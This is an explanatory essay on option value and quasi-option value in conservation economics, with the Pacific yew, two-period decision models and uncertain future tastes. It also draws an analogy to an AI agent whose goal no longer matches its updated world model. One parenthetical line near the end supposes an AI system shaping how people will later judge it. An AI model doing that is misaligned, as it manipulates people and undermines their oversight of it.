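# Conserving species of unknown future value as a model for an AI unsure what its values mean

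## Why protect something whose future value is unknown?

Conservationists often defend species and ecosystems that have no known use. They argue that nobody can tell today how a living thing will prove useful or what later people will care about, and that extinction permanently removes the choice. Economists call the value of keeping something available for possible later use its option value. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists, biologists and lawyers have tried to define it, measure it and write rules based on it.

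The Pacific yew, *Taxus brevifolia*, is a well-documented case. It is a slow-growing conifer, seldom taller than 15 metres, found in forests between Alaska and California. *Taxus brevifolia Nutt*, a profile that Bolsinger and Jaramillo wrote for the US Forest Service around 1990, describes how crews logging the Douglas firs above the yews cut the yews or knocked them over, then burned most of them with the debris. In August 1962 Arthur Barclay, a botanist at the US Department of Agriculture, sampled stem, fruit and bark from a yew in Washington State. His department was supplying plants to the National Cancer Institute, which had begun to screen plant extracts for activity against tumours. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery of Camptothecin and Taxol*, he apparently picked the yew because the plan was to collect at random.

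The bark extract killed cancer cells in culture. Other laboratories declined to study it further, since most plants that toxic also kill healthy cells. Monroe Wall and Mansukh Wani, at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, isolated the active compound, which Wall named taxol, and published its structure in 1971. In 1979 the pharmacologist Susan Horwitz showed that taxol worked by a previously unknown mechanism. Earlier drugs kept a cell from building microtubules, the fine filaments it needs to divide, whereas taxol made the cell build so many that it could not coordinate its division. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for ovarian cancer in December 1992, thirty years after Barclay's visit.

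The yew story needs some qualification as evidence. The timber trade considered the tree useless, but Native American peoples made tools, weapons, bowls and medicines from it, and by the mid-1980s Japanese buyers were paying $3,600 per thousand board feet for the logs, mostly to carve. Logging had not brought the species close to extinction, because many rootstocks survived and sprouted again. Taxol is also an unusual result. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Pioneering Perspective*, collectors gathered over 30,000 samples for cancer testing between 1960 and 1981, and anyone who takes the yew as a guide to the next obscure tree will badly overrate its chances of yielding a drug.

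Most other yews contain taxol too. The French chemist Pierre Potier later made it from a compound in the needles of the common English yew, which grow back. But he knew which molecule to make because Wall and Wani had already found it in the Pacific species. We don't know whether somebody would have found it without the Pacific yew. Still, no estimate of the tree's value in 1960 could have included taxol.

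Discovering the yew's medical value also created a new threat to it. The National Cancer Institute calculated that supplying every ovarian cancer patient with the drug from bark would kill 360,000 yews. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that ten environmental organisations, backed by cancer researchers, petitioned the US government that year to list the tree as a threatened species.

### What economists mean by option value

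Economists would start with use value, the worth people get from using a thing, whether they cut it for fence posts, extract a drug from it or depend on the forest it grows in for clean water. Cost-benefit analysis, in which governments add up a project's gains and losses in money, handles use value well enough when somebody can estimate it. It works badly when the estimate is little more than a guess and the project is irreversible, meaning that people could not undo it later or could do so only at far too high a cost. Extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that there are many degrees of irreversibility. For example, a cleared primary forest may grow back into a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

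In his book *Resource Conservation* (1952), the Berkeley agricultural economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued that some resources have a critical zone, a level of depletion at which recovery becomes uneconomic or impossible. He thought society should pay the usually modest cost of staying out of that zone, much as a household pays for insurance, and he called this rule the safe minimum standard. Later economists' version requires people to keep a species at a viable level unless the social cost is unacceptably high. The rule does not depend on an estimate of what the species is worth.

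In a 1964 article, Burton Weisbrod considered a private owner of a park, such as Sequoia National Park, who decides to close it because admission fees do not cover its costs. Many people who have never bought a ticket might want to visit some day and would pay something now to keep that possibility, but the owner has no way of charging them. The fees therefore understate what the park is worth, and closing it may be a mistake even though it loses money, especially if nobody can reopen it afterwards.

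His successors narrowed the idea, and the word has had two senses ever since. Part of what a possible visitor would pay is just the expected worth of a visit, which an ordinary analysis already counts. In the stricter, older economic sense option value is only what she would pay on top of that:

option value = option price − expected consumer surplus

Option price is the most a person would pay today for access to a place while she is unsure whether she will want to visit. Consumer surplus is what a visit would be worth to her beyond the price of the ticket. Option value is the option price minus the expected consumer surplus. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will want a visit that would give her a surplus of $100, so her expected surplus is $10. If she dislikes risk and would pay $12 now to be sure of access, her option value is $2. Option value can also be negative,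 for instance if she would want to visit only in prosperous years, when an extra hundred dollars matters least to her. The OECD reads the evidence as showing that leaving option value out causes no major error in practice. Conservationists rely heavily on the term, but most of them use it to mean the value of keeping something available at all.

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, widened the argument in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). He noted that some people value a wild canyon or a rare animal they never expect to see, and would feel its loss. Economists now call this existence value. Krutilla also thought that the value of irreplaceable natural things should rise relative to everything else, because technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but cannot recreate a lost species. An analysis that uses today's prices will therefore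 undervalue them.

Then in 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified a reason to delay irreversible choices that doesn't depend on risk aversion. Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying such a choice when information is expected before the next chance to choose. If a government leaves a forest standing this year, it can use what it learns in the meantime to decide whether to clear it next year, an option it loses by clearing the forest now. Quasi-option value is usually calculated with a two-period model, and it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

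An article in Resources, the magazine of Krutilla's old institute, describes both the risk premium and the value of delay, but concludes that the option value of conservation is nearly impossible to calculate today. It recommends hedging instead, by protecting a varied portfolio of lands, species and food webs.

### From option value to "maintenance of options"

Biologists made a looser version of the same case in the same years. Faith (2021), in *Valuation and Appreciation of Biodiversity*, traces it through several early statements. Caryl Haskins, reporting on a scientists' meeting in 1974, wrote that plants and animals that seem dispensable may one day prove to be valuable resources. Norman Myers argued in 1976 that future generations should keep the option to use species in ways nobody has yet worked out. The Brundtland Report of 1987 treated the loss of species as a limit on what later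 generations can choose.

Most governments now meet the idea through the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments much as the climate panel does for the climate. IPBES sorts what nature does for people into eighteen categories, such as pollination, food, medicines and the regulation of fresh water. The last is "maintenance of options", the capacity of ecosystems, habitats, species or genotypes to keep options open in support of a good quality of life. Unlike most of the others, this category covers the chance of benefits that nobody has identified.

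IPBES tracks maintenance of options using phylogenetic diversity (PD), the total branch length of the evolutionary tree that joins a set of species. Species on long, separate branches have had more time to evolve traits of their own, so a set with a high PD should have more feature diversity, the variety of traits both known and unknown. Brauman, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) report that PD has been falling in *Status and Trends*, the chapter of the IPBES global assessment that reviewed over 2,000 studies of such trends. Maintenance of options is therefore among the 14 of 18 categories that have declined since 1970. In *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*, the version that governments approved, Díaz, Settele and colleagues (2019) put around a million species at risk of extinction and warned that a loss of diversity can permanently reduce future options. Farm animals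 have also lost diversity, with 559 of the 6,190 domesticated mammal breeds used for food and agriculture extinct by 2016.

The panel launched its newest report, on business, in February 2026. According to IUCN's *IPBES Business and Biodiversity Report highlights collaboration needed* (2026), the report warns of an accelerating decline in biodiversity and nature's contributions in general. The trend for maintenance of options in particular comes from the 2019 assessment.

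A falling PD score is good evidence that variety is shrinking. Concluding that future benefits are shrinking too requires a further inference, which the philosopher Donald Maier has disputed. Current use is poor evidence for or against that inference, because people can draw more from a stock even as it shrinks. Brauman and colleagues report that drug discovery from natural sources has increased, largely because techniques improved and researchers turned to marine organisms and fungi, while an estimated 21% of known medicinal plants are under threat.

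### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows what it will be worth" can mean quite different things, and the yew happens to illustrate each of them.

People may not know what a species can do. Taxol was in yew bark long before anyone looked, and a chemist with the right test could have found it at any time. Research can resolve this kind of ignorance, but researchers also need to ask the right question. Barclay's sample was informative only because the cancer institute had built a programme to screen it, and Horwitz discovered a mechanism that nobody had known to look for.

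People may also not know what their successors will want, and studying a species' chemistry won't tell them. When the cancer institute ordered 7,000 pounds of yew bark in 1977, an amount that would require killing about 1,500 trees, environmentalists objected because of the yew's place in the old-growth forests of the Pacific Northwest. A forester in 1900 could have known every fact about the tree's wood and bark without foreseeing that people would come to care about such forests as they stood. We can learn what later people want only by waiting, and what they want may depend on what they inherit.

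The remaining kind of uncertainty is harder to see because it concerns how people word the question. Botanists first classed the Pacific yew as a variety of the European yew, *Taxus baccata*. Under that classification, the American tree could have gone extinct without violating a policy of saving every species, since European yews still grew in English churchyards. Bolsinger and Jaramillo note that the Pacific yew's tree and shrub forms may or may not be distinct subspecies; nobody had established which. If the goal is to preserve a source of taxol, a single species is arguably too narrow a unit, since most yews contain it. Asking what a species is worth assumes that species are the right unit to value. The IPBES definition lists ecosystems, habitats, species and genotypes side by side, which is sensible for an assessment but of little help to an official who can protect only some of them.

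Arguments for conservation often shift between different kinds of uncertainty about value. A drug discovered in a wild species shows that species have undiscovered properties, but it is then used to argue that future people's wishes deserve protection, or that the species list is the right thing to protect. The difference matters because the value of delay depends on what can be learned in the meantime. A screening programme can produce results within a few years, but finding out what a later generation wants may take longer than any official can delay a decision. If the categories themselves change, new information can't simply fill in a missing number, because someone also has to decide what the old number measured.

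### The same question for an AI agent

An artificial agent can face all three. This comparison is an inference from the work of the economists and biologists above, who wrote about living nature. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a forest and gives it a reward function, the rule that scores states or actions for an agent and so defines its task. This one awards a point for every tree species on a list that survives the year. The list belongs to an ontology, the set of things and categories that an agent or a society uses to describe the world. The system then improves its model until it describes the forest as populations exchanging genes, and nothing in the new model corresponds neatly to the entries on the list. Its goal now refers to things that its model no longer contains. Peter de Blanc, who in 2011 proposed a method for translating a goal from an old model into a new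 one, called this an ontological crisis.

The problem can also start with the people in charge, who may decide that by "species" they meant every distinct population, or the forest's capacity to yield new medicines. Each is a value interpretation, one possible reading of what an agent's stated goals or principles require. The system still has to act before the question is settled, and some of its actions, such as felling the last stand of an unlisted tree, are irreversible. It has to decide how much weight to give things that have no value under its present reading of the goal but might have value under another.

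## How is the value of waiting calculated?

Economists can calculate the value of waiting for a tract of wild land, at least in theory. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs nobody can predict with confidence. They showed that in some important cases the uncertainty lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Michael Hanemann, an economist at Berkeley, later restated the problem that they and Claude Henry had posed in simpler notation, which Fisher adopted in his own papers. These economists wrote about land, and applying their method to an AI agent deciding whether to fell an unlisted stand of trees is an inference from their work.

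### A choice in two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe a planner who decides what share of a tract to develop in period one (d1) and what further share to develop in period two (d2). Development is permanent, so the developed share in period two, d1 + d2, can't be smaller than d1. The planner knows what each choice would yield in period one but not in period two. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits change linearly with the area developed. If developing one hectare is worthwhile, so is developing all of them, and she need only compare developing nothing in period one (d1 = 0) with developing the whole tract (d1 = 1).

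B1(d1) is the benefit in period one, from developed and wild land together. B2(d1 + d2, θ) is the benefit in period two, where θ stands for whatever she doesn't yet know, such as whether some plant contains a drug, or even what people will want by then. Her calculation depends on whether she will learn θ before period two. If she won't, she has to work with averages. Writing E[...] for an expected value, preserving the land now is worth

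V*(0) = B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}

She works out the average result of leaving the land wild and the average result of developing it in period two, and takes the larger. If she will learn θ in time, preserving the land now is worth

V̂(0) = B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}]

Here she picks the better use for each possible value of θ, and only then averages. Developing the land now is worth the same in both cases, because by the time she learns anything she has no land left to decide about:

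V*(1) = V̂(1) = B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)]

Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of preserving:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0)

The value of waiting can't be negative. A planner who learns θ is free to ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so the chance to learn can't make her worse off on average. (This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum of two numbers is a convex function.) The prospect of learning can raise the value of preserving but doesn't change the value of developing, so it can only move her towards waiting.

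### A worked example

In this invented example, developed land yields 4 in period two. Wild land yields 10 in period two with probability 0.3, perhaps because a plant there cures a disease, and otherwise yields 0. In period one, wild land yields nothing, while developing it yields a bonus of g.

Without learning, the planner expects 3 from wild land in period two and 4 from developed land, so she would develop then, and preserving now is worth 4. With learning, she keeps the land wild if it turns out to be worth 10 and develops it otherwise, so preserving now is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The quasi-option value is 5.8 − 4 = 1.8.

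Developing now is worth g + 4. Waiting is worth 5.8 if the planner takes into account that she will learn something, and 4 if she doesn't. If g is 1, developing now is worth 5, so she should wait, though she would clear the land if she ignored the learning. If g is 3, developing now is worth 7, and she should clear the land even though she can never undo it and would have learned more by waiting. The decision changes at g = 1.8. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, not that an irreversible project is always a mistake.

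They described quasi-option value as a tax that would correct a careless analysis. An analyst who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will compare 4 with g + 4 and favour developing for any positive g. Subtracting 1.8 from the value of developing gives the right answer. Fisher (1997) writes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the mistake of using averages in this way.

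A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, V̂(0) − V̂(1). When g is 3, for example, the net benefit of preserving is −1.2, but the quasi-option value is still 1.8. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to the analysis. It is a result of doing the analysis properly. An analyst who has calculated that preserving is worth 5.8 has already counted the value of learning, so adding 1.8 would count it twice.

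Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a perennial teosinte, a wild relative of corn found in the 1970s through a deliberate search in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could save them a lot of money. Fisher and Hanemann supposed that the best possible hybrid would be worth $6.82 billion and that the chance of any benefit was one in four. They gave development of the tract a 90% chance of some benefit, worth up to $7 billion. On these figures, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, and developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preserving by more than that amount.

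They called the example partly hypothetical and admitted to cheating, since they did the calculation after the plant had been found. In a real case, the planner would have to study the area, list what grows there and guess the chance that any of it is useful. The $0.328 billion estimate is only as reliable as the one-in-four guess used to calculate it.

### When waiting is worth nothing

Suppose the planner could undo development for free. She would develop now, collect g, and restore the wild land in period two if it proved to be worth 10. That plan is worth g + 5.8, so waiting is never better. She still benefits from learning what the land is worth, but she doesn't have to delay development to use that information.

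Now suppose that restoring the land costs c. She will restore it only if 10 − c is more than 4, in which case developing now is worth g + 5.8 − 0.3c. The advantage of waiting, before she subtracts the lost bonus, is 0.3c. It grows with c until c reaches 6, where it equals the full 1.8 and restoring the land is no longer worthwhile. The argument therefore works even when an action is physically possible to undo.

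Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate the asymmetry with Yellowstone's geysers. Congress can repeal the park's protection at any time. But if a power company drew off the superheated water to generate electricity, the underground pressure would eventually drop too far for the geysers to erupt, and no engineer could restore them. Fisher and Krutilla add that people can disagree about whether a restored place is the same place. A replanted forest may satisfy campers, but someone who wants land that industry has never touched will regard it as a copy.

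Waiting is also worth nothing if the information doesn't arrive in time. If the researchers finish before period two with probability q, preserving now is worth 4 + 1.8q. With g at 1, the planner should wait only if q is above about 56%. Unreliable information also lowers the value of waiting. Suppose a test of the plants gives the right answer four times out of five, whether or not they are valuable. Preserving is then worth 4.88, so with g at 1 she should develop, which is worth 5.

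Even timely and accurate research has no value here if it can't change the decision. In the example, the planner keeps the land wild in period two only if she thinks the chance of a 10 is above 40%. A study that could move her estimate from 30% to 25% or 35%, but no further, has a quasi-option value of zero. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) proves a more general version of this for resources that people extract over many periods, such as forests or fossil fuels. In that setting, the prospect of better information leads to more caution only if some of the possible findings would show that past extraction was excessive and others would not.

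Research also costs money, and Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in a 1985 note that nobody should pay more for information than they expect to gain from it. When g is 1 in the example, learning raises the planner's best result from 5 to 5.8, so she should pay at most 0.8 for it. If she waits without doing research, she may learn nothing, just as nobody learned of taxol until the National Cancer Institute began screening plants.

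### Developing part of the land

The argument so far has assumed that the planner develops either all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of his conclusions need to change when the planner can develop any share of the land. Fisher and Krutilla report his finding that the central result, that a planner who expects to learn will develop less at first, does not always hold in that case.

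Expecting to learn more can make a planner build sooner, as an invented example shows. She can leave a bay alone, build a harbour on half of it, or build on all of it. Leaving it alone will certainly yield 5 in period two. Depending on how trade develops, one size of harbour will yield 9 and the other nothing, and she thinks each size equally likely to be the right one. Building in period one also brings a bonus of 0.2 for half the bay or 0.4 for all of it. If she will never learn which size is right, she should leave the bay alone, since the half harbour is worth 4.7 on average and the full one 4.9. If she will learn before period two, leaving the bay alone in period one is worth 9, because she can then build the right harbour. But building half now is worth 9.2, because both possible answers call for at least half a harbour, so starting on that half rules out nothing she would later want.

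The general condition comes from a 1980 theorem by Larry Epstein, which De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, calls the most useful tool available. A planner who expects to learn has the same objective as one who doesn't, plus the value of the information, which depends on her first step. If that value always falls as the first step gets larger, she will take a smaller first step than a planner who doesn't expect to learn. In the land example, the value of the information falls from 1.8 if she waits to 0 if she develops everything. In the harbour example, it rises from 4 to 4.5 when she builds half, so she takes a larger first step instead.

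The cautious conclusion still holds in some cases between the two. Fisher and Krutilla divide a large area into plots, each with its own linear benefits, and assume that developing one plot doesn't affect the value of the others. The planner then decides plot by plot, and she develops less of the whole area if she expects to learn. They concede that independence is the less plausible of these two assumptions. It often fails in a forest, because clearing one plot can cut off the animals in the next.

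Protection can also have irreversible costs. De Lara cites several economists who make this point about environmental policy. A country that replaces its power stations to cut emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. So the prospect of learning more about the climate gives governments one reason to delay emissions and another to delay spending on cutting them. He calls the overall effect elusive. Which reason is stronger depends on the damages and costs that the two-period model takes as given.

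### When developing is how people learn

The model also assumes that the planner learns θ whether or not she develops, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. They call it dependent learning when people can learn only by developing. Their example is the search for oil off the California coast, where an oil company may not know whether a structure under the seabed holds enough oil until it drills exploratory wells. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development.

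If the planner learns by developing land, the amount worth developing depends on how much she must develop to learn. Suppose that in the worked example she can find out what wild land is worth only by clearing some of it, and that clearing a tenth is enough. With g at 1, that tenth is worth 5 per unit of land and the rest 5.8, so the trial is worth 5.72 per unit on average. This is better than clearing everything, which is worth 5, or doing nothing, which is worth 4 because she learns nothing. If she had to clear the whole tract to learn, the knowledge would be useless because no wild land would be left. Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed in 1976 that it can even be worth developing a little just to find out whether the development is irreversible.

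Fisher and Hanemann thought that dependent learning was the less common case in conservation. Doubts about wild land usually concern the environmental cost of developing it or the benefits of keeping it, and biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. Fisher and Krutilla add that such research, if anything, needs the habitat intact. That seems right for chemistry, but less clearly so for how an ecosystem copes with damage, which researchers may be able to learn only by watching some damage happen.

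Some experiments also can't be done on a small scale. Nobody can fence off part of the atmosphere and fill it with carbon dioxide. Fisher and Krutilla also discuss chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators, which escape mostly after the appliance has been scrapped. Any damage to the ozone layer, and the skin cancers that follow, would appear later still. People who kept using the gases to learn about them might discover the harm only after causing much more that had yet to appear.

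### Other values with the same name

Unlike quasi-option value, the older risk premium that economists developed from Weisbrod's park can be negative. One reason is that keeping a place wild also carries risks, such as the floods and power failures that Fisher and Krutilla mention, which a dam might have prevented. A risk-averse person who lives downstream may pay to avoid those risks, and that payment counts against preservation. Disputes about whether "option value" is positive have often been about which of the two quantities the term refers to.

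A third version comes from finance. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to build a factory with a call option, the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. Their option value is the most an investor can get if she can invest now or wait and learn more first, minus the most she can get if she must invest now or never. Fisher claimed in his 1997 paper that this is the same as quasi-option value. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels their shared terms, which works only if waiting is the best choice both with and without learning.

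Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the two values differ, and works out how they are related. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the planner waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what she gains by being able to wait, after subtracting what she gives up. The land example gives these results:

| Quantity | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
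| Quasi-option value | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Net benefit of preserving | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 0.8 | 0 |

Traeger also shows that comparing a project's net present value with the quasi-option value alone can lead to the wrong decision. The usual net present value compares developing now with never developing. When g is 1, developing now is worth 5 and leaving the land wild forever is worth 3, so the net present value is 2. This exceeds the quasi-option value of 1.8, which would suggest developing now, but waiting is better. The comparison omits what Traeger calls the simple option value, the worth of still being able to develop later even if nobody learns anything, which is 1 in this example. Developing now is better only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values, here 2.8.

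Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler decision rule, because the planner waits whenever it is positive. He prefers quasi-option value for explaining a decision, since it shows how much of the gain comes from learning. He also shows that an impatient planner may do better not to wait. In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 1.5 on average, but one period later, so it is better only if the planner values next period's benefits at more than two-thirds of today's.

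### Why unknown odds change the answer

All these calculations give the planner definite probabilities, so she faces what economists call risk. If she didn't trust any particular figure for the odds, she would face ambiguity, which many people dislike more than risk. Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers (2024), in *The Economic Value of Biodiversity Preservation*, find that risk and ambiguity have opposite effects.

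In the model, a farmer has two varieties, such as two kinds of apple, whose values rise and fall at random. He sells the more valuable one and can pay to maintain the other in case it overtakes the first. He abandons the spare when its value falls too far below that of the variety he sells, and he can't get it back. Larger swings in value make him keep the spare for longer, because he can switch to it if its value rises sharply and loses only the cost of upkeep if it falls. He also has more reason to keep both if their values tend to move in opposite directions, as the prices of cherries and Granny Smith apples do in the Italian market data that Agliardi and colleagues examined.

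The model adds ambiguity by letting the farmer give less weight to good news. A farmer who trusts the odds treats a rise and a fall as equally likely and gives each a weight of 0.5. One who is wary of the odds might give a rise a weight of only 0.45 or 0.4 and give the rest to a fall. In one set of simulations, the farmer kept both varieties in about 44% of the possible combinations of values when a rise had a weight of 0.5, 26% when it had a weight of 0.45, and 16% when it had a weight of 0.4.

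The wary farmer expects slower growth from each variety, especially the one whose value swings more. With a weight of 0.4 and annual volatility of 30%, the growth rate he expects falls by six percentage points. He also perceives volatility as lower, but only by about 2%, so most of the effect presumably comes from the lower growth. The spare variety is worth keeping for its possible future value, which he now estimates to be lower. Subsidies also influence him much less. Without any policy, a farmer who wasn't wary dropped one of the varieties in about 31% of cases. When Agliardi and colleagues let him harvest only 90% of that variety but paid him a subsidy of 20% of its value, the figure fell to about 17%. For the wary farmer, the same subsidy made a difference of only 2.4%. They conclude that governments should keep conservation rules clear and stable as well as paying for conservation.

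The land example shows the same effect. Suppose the planner thinks the chance of wild land being worth 10 is between 10% and 50%, and to be safe she uses 10%. Preserving with learning is then worth 4.6 instead of 5.8, and the quasi-option value drops from 1.8 to 0.6. With g at 1, she now develops the land.

This result depends on which odds are unknown. In both cases they concern the benefits of the thing that may be lost, so assuming the worst means assuming that it is useless. If the planner were instead unsure what developed land would yield, assuming the worst would favour waiting, because waiting commits her to development in only some of the possible outcomes. Agliardi and colleagues also suggest that the public, unlike investors, takes the present state of the world as its reference point and so sees an extinction as a loss, and that people who see it that way will want more conservation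 than a neutral calculation supports.

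## What if future people's preferences are the unknown?

So far the planner has mostly been waiting for facts. If she is waiting to find out what people will want, her task is harder, because what she does in period one may change what they want.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one later, as they do when they book a restaurant a week ahead. A diner who is sure she will want fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. Kreps wanted to explain why some people prefer a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone. These people have a preference for flexibility, meaning they want more options later because they don't know what they will want.

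He proved that such a diner chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, provided that she ranks menus consistently and meets two conditions. Removing a dish never makes a menu better for her. And if adding chicken to a menu of fish and steak makes it no better, then adding chicken to any longer menu that includes fish and steak makes that no better either. Her value for a menu A then has the form

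V(A) = p1 × max u1(a) + p2 × max u2(a) + ...

Here u1(a) is what dish a is worth to her under taste 1, p1 is the chance that she will have that taste, and each maximum runs over the dishes on menu A. As in the calculation of quasi-option value, she picks the best option for each possibility before averaging, but the possibilities are now her future tastes.

In another invented example, a town owns a wetland that it could turn into a reservoir. Its people may turn out to have either of two preferences, which the town considers equally likely.

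| What the town keeps possible | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Reservoir only | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The town can keep both options open by leaving the marsh undrained and the valley free of houses until it finds out what its people want. Doing so is worth 3.5 more than committing to the wetland, so the town should be willing to give up as much as 3.5 for it. If the town already knew which taste its people would have, or if both tastes favoured the wetland, waiting would be worth no more than the better single option.

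Kreps's first condition rules out people who would rather have fewer options. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, dropped it, so their theory also covers a dieter who books a restaurant that serves no cake. A legislature that protects a park to limit its successors' choices may have a similar motive. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also showed that a person's rankings of menus determine an essentially unique set of possible later tastes. By then Kreps had reinterpreted his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, the diner acts as if she had a list of possible tastes, even if she couldn't write one down.

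This is encouraging for conservationists, who can rarely say what later people might want. But the theorem derives the possible tastes from the choices of one person deciding for herself. Officials who decide for later generations have no such choices to observe, so they have to specify the possible tastes and their probabilities themselves.

### When uncertain tastes justify keeping more

In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) found that the possibility of later people caring far more about nature than present people do isn't always enough reason to conserve more of it. They modelled a society that draws down a fixed, irreplaceable stock of a resource over an unlimited future and gives less weight to later benefits.

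In their first version, people value the resource only for what they use, as with oil. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. With probability q, the benefit of using any given amount rises by a proportion α, and with probability 1 − q it falls by a proportion β. The average strength of later tastes, compared with present ones, is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If Γ is 1, the best rate of use is the same as if tastes would never change. For example, if the taste for oil is equally likely to rise or fall by half, the society has no reason to save extra oil. If the society knows the date of the change, it should use less oil at first when Γ is above 1 and more when Γ is below 1.

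A longer menu is worth more only if people with different tastes would pick different dishes. Here, the difference in taste raises or lowers the benefit of every plan for the oil in the same proportion. The best plan is therefore the same for both tastes, and people with either one would use what they inherit in the same way. The only reason left for saving more oil is that later people will, on average, get more out of it.

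In the second version, people also value the stock itself, as they might value a forest or the variety of species in a region, and the change in taste affects only how much they value it. The society then stops before it has used everything. Suppose, for illustration, that it discounts at 5% a year, that the first unit it uses brings a benefit of 1, and that when S units are left, an extra one brings a benefit of 1/S every year. Leaving a unit unused forever is then worth 20/S, so the society stops at 20 units, where leaving a unit is worth as much as using it. It would stop at 30 units if people valued the stock 50% more, and at 10 if they valued it 50% less.

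Beltratti and colleagues proved that a society that has yet to learn how tastes will change keeps an amount between those extremes. This may be more than, equal to, or less than the 20 units it would keep if tastes never changed, and it is less if the chance that people will come to value nature more is small. They concluded that to justify keeping more, we have to believe that later people will on average care more about nature, not just that they may.

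They proved this for the first version, but the invented numbers suggest that it is too strict for the second. Suppose the society has 20 units left, and the value of the stock is equally likely to rise or fall by half. A unit left standing will be worth 1.5 if the value rises. If the value falls, the unit will be worth only 0.5 as part of the stock, but the society can get more than that by using it. The unit's average value is therefore above 1, so the society should keep more than 20 units even though the uncertainty is balanced. This is because it can cut down a forest that people turn out not to want, but in this model it can't grow one back. Beltratti and colleagues suspected that the freedom to use the stock later would favour conservation, but said they could not yet prove it. So the prospect of changing tastes is a better argument for keeping a forest that people value standing than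 for leaving oil in the ground.

They also proposed a government tax on using up the resource, to make private owners allow for a possible change in taste. The tax would equal the difference that the possible change makes to the resource's proper price. For oil with Γ at 1, it would be zero.

### When the choice changes the taste

In both versions, nothing the present generation does affects the odds. Beltratti and colleagues mention that later people may value nature less because their world may be more synthetic than ours, and that they may be happy with such a world. But decisions like the town's make the world more synthetic, so they could also change the odds.

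Suppose that building the reservoir makes taste 2 certain. Children grow up swimming and sailing on it, and in time nobody remembers the marsh. The reservoir now scores 9. If keeping both possible costs 1, it scores 8.5, so the town should build, even though the reservoir was the worst of the three choices when the town couldn't influence tastes. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If protecting the wetland forever made taste 1 certain, it would score 10 and beat both. On this calculation, a town that can shape tastes does best by closing off one option and bringing up people who won't miss it. (By inference, an AI system that influences how people later judge it raises the same problem.)

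Martin Krieger, who studied urban planning, argued along these lines in a 1973 Science article, "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" He thought that people learn to want rare environments, and that public policy could teach them to want environments that are cheaper to supply. Los Angeles County had already put up plastic trees beside a road where a new culvert had left at most 18 inches of soil, too little for living trees. Vandals tore down a number of them, and the county stopped planting them.

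*Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren, 2025), a doctoral thesis in political theory, sets out the philosopher Mark Sagoff's argument. Sagoff agrees that present choices largely determine later preferences. He thinks that people with nothing to compare it to might mistake a gondola cruise on an artificial river for a wilderness experience. But he concludes that, since we will shape future people's preferences anyway, we should bring them up to value what we know to be good, rather than leave them dumps, strip mines and highways. He would presumably protect the wetland forever, but because he thinks wetlands are better than reservoirs, not because the plan scores 10.

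Tastes can also change without anybody intending it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses only from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If the town's residents forgot the marsh, a survey of their wishes would not show its loss.

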